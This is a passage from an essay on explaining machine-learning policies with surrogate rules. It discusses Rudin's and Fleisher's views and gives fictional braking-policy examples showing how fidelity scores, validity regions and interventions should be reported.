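In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin argues that an explanation fitted after training must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the original model everywhere, nobody would need the original. For important decisions, she would therefore use a model that people can read directly.

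The first part of this argument is weaker for a rule with a stated region. The formula 6x₁ + 3x₂ is much simpler than the network it came from and has no error inside its polytope. It is wrong outside, but a report that gives the polytope limits the claim to the inside. The second part is convincing when a readable model can perform the task, as the single-test tree did when it earned the maximum score on cart-pole. But the HalfCheetah tree had thousands of nodes, too many for anyone to take in. An auditor who examines another company's model also cannot replace it.

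In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, the philosopher Will Fleisher (2022) replies that a false model can provide real understanding, as idealised models do in science. The ideal gas law, for example, falsely treats molecules as points that don't attract each other, but it still explains why the pressure in a sealed container rises with temperature. On this view, a surrogate can misrepresent most of a network and still help people understand its decisions.

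I would put more weight on this defence for some surrogates than for others, if the comparison with physics is to hold.

The gas law is useful because physicists know which of its assumptions are false, know roughly when that starts to matter, and have tested its predictions by heating and compressing gases. A surrogate with only a fidelity score has none of this support. In the example of the two speed sensors, the rule that uses only the satellite receiver matches the policy in every visited state, but it uses the wrong sensor. This error can't be defended as an idealisation, because the rule is no simpler than the true one.

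On Rudin's position, someone who reports a rule must explain why they didn't use a readable model instead, ideally by giving the performance of one trained for the same task. Where mistakes have serious consequences, they must also report the surrogate's error rate. On Fleisher's position, they must state a purpose, describe what the rule leaves out, and give evidence that the omissions don't matter for that purpose. A single report can do all of this, and Rudin and Fleisher both accept that the surrogate is false in places.

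### Four rules, each reported in three ways

The figures in the following reports on the braking policy are fictional. The first rule is "braking force = 0.8 × closing speed − 0.1 × distance".

- Over-read: "The policy considers closing speed eight times as important as distance."
- Fidelity alone: "On 2,000 visited states near this one, the formula matched the policy's braking force with an R² of 0.94."
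- Checked region: "For closing speeds of 8 to 14 m/s and distances of 10 to 30 m, the formula was within 0.3 of the policy's force in all 459 fresh visited states, each from a different episode. In 100 of these states, raising the closing speed by 1 m/s at a fixed distance increased the force by 0.6 to 1.0. The region contains 12 percent of visited states."

The first version would be wrong even if the network used this exact formula, because the ratio of 8 depends on the units. With distance in feet, the second coefficient would be about 0.03.

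The second rule is the decision path "distance ≤ 12, closing speed > 3, so brake".

- Over-read: "The policy first checks whether the obstacle is within 12 metres, and then whether the car is approaching it at more than 3 m/s."
- Fidelity alone: "The tree chose the same action as the policy in 92 percent of visited states from held-out episodes."
- Checked region and intervention: "The policy braked in all 459 fresh visited states that reach this leaf, each from a different episode. The training distances nearest to the threshold were 11.2 and 12.8 metres. Moving the obstacle from 11 to 13 metres, with everything else fixed, stopped the braking in only 31 of 50 states."

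The last sentence belongs in the report because it is evidence against the threshold. The path correctly predicts braking inside the leaf, but the policy has no sharp limit at 12 metres that applies in every state. Readers could not have learned either fact from the overall figure of 92 percent.

The third rule is the feature list "pedestrian +0.5, red light +0.5", which LIME gives with a very wide bandwidth for a policy that brakes if either is present.

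- Over-read: "The pedestrian and the red light each caused half of the braking."
- Fidelity alone: "A linear model with these weights fitted the policy's outputs on the changed inputs with an R² of 0.67."
- Intervention: "In this scene, the policy still braked after the removal of either the pedestrian or the red light, but not after the removal of both."

Here the intervention takes four queries, including one on the unchanged scene, and describes the policy's response better than the weights do. It covers only one scene, so a general claim would require repeating it in other scenes.

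The fourth rule is the value split "safety +5, speed −2", which compares braking with driving on. Researchers fitted it to an agent that had learned only the total value.

- Over-read: "The agent braked because it values safety more than speed."
- Fidelity alone: "The fitted components add up to within 0.1 of the agent's own action values. Other splits would fit equally well."
- Simulation and intervention: "Over 1,000 simulated runs for each action, braking earned on average 5.1 more safety reward and 2.0 less speed reward than driving on. None of five agents retrained without the safety reward braked in this state."

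The simulations support the split as a forecast, and the retraining supports the claim that the safety reward taught agents to brake here. Neither shows that the original agent computes a separate number for safety. To show this, a researcher would have to find such a number inside the network, change it and see whether the agent still brakes.

### What a report should state

The procedure for checking a region produces most of the numbers a reader needs. A report should give them next to the rule, because readers may see the rule without the paper around it:

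- The original model and the surrogate, including which version of the model the researchers tested. If the rule's features are not the model's own inputs, the report should say how they relate.
- The inputs used to fit the rule and the settings that affect it, such as the bandwidth or the depth limit. If refitting on fresh samples changes a sign or reorders the features, readers need to know how often.
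- The inputs used to test the rule, how many there were, and how many separate episodes they came from.
- The tolerance, why it is small enough for the intended use, and whether the researchers chose it before they saw the results.
- The limits of the validity region, its purity and its coverage. If nobody has looked for a region, the report should say that the rule applies only to the explained input, and give its error there.
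- The tests made, with their failures. This includes changes to inputs, closed-loop runs and changes to internal components.
- The tests not made, and the claims that remain unsupported as a result.
- How the researchers selected the example. A rule picked from hundreds because it looked sensible is weak evidence about the others.

The published rule should also be the one that the researchers tested, and not a shortened version like the printed LunarLander trees.

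People who control both a model and its explanation can make the explanation look harmless when the model is not. A report is therefore more credible if outsiders can query the model and repeat the tests on inputs they choose.

The list of tests that were not run is the easiest item to leave out, and it does the most to prevent over-reading. For the braking formula, the list could be one sentence, such as "We did not test wet roads, sensor faults or the network's internal steps." Without it, a reader can't tell whether the formula passed those tests or they were never run.
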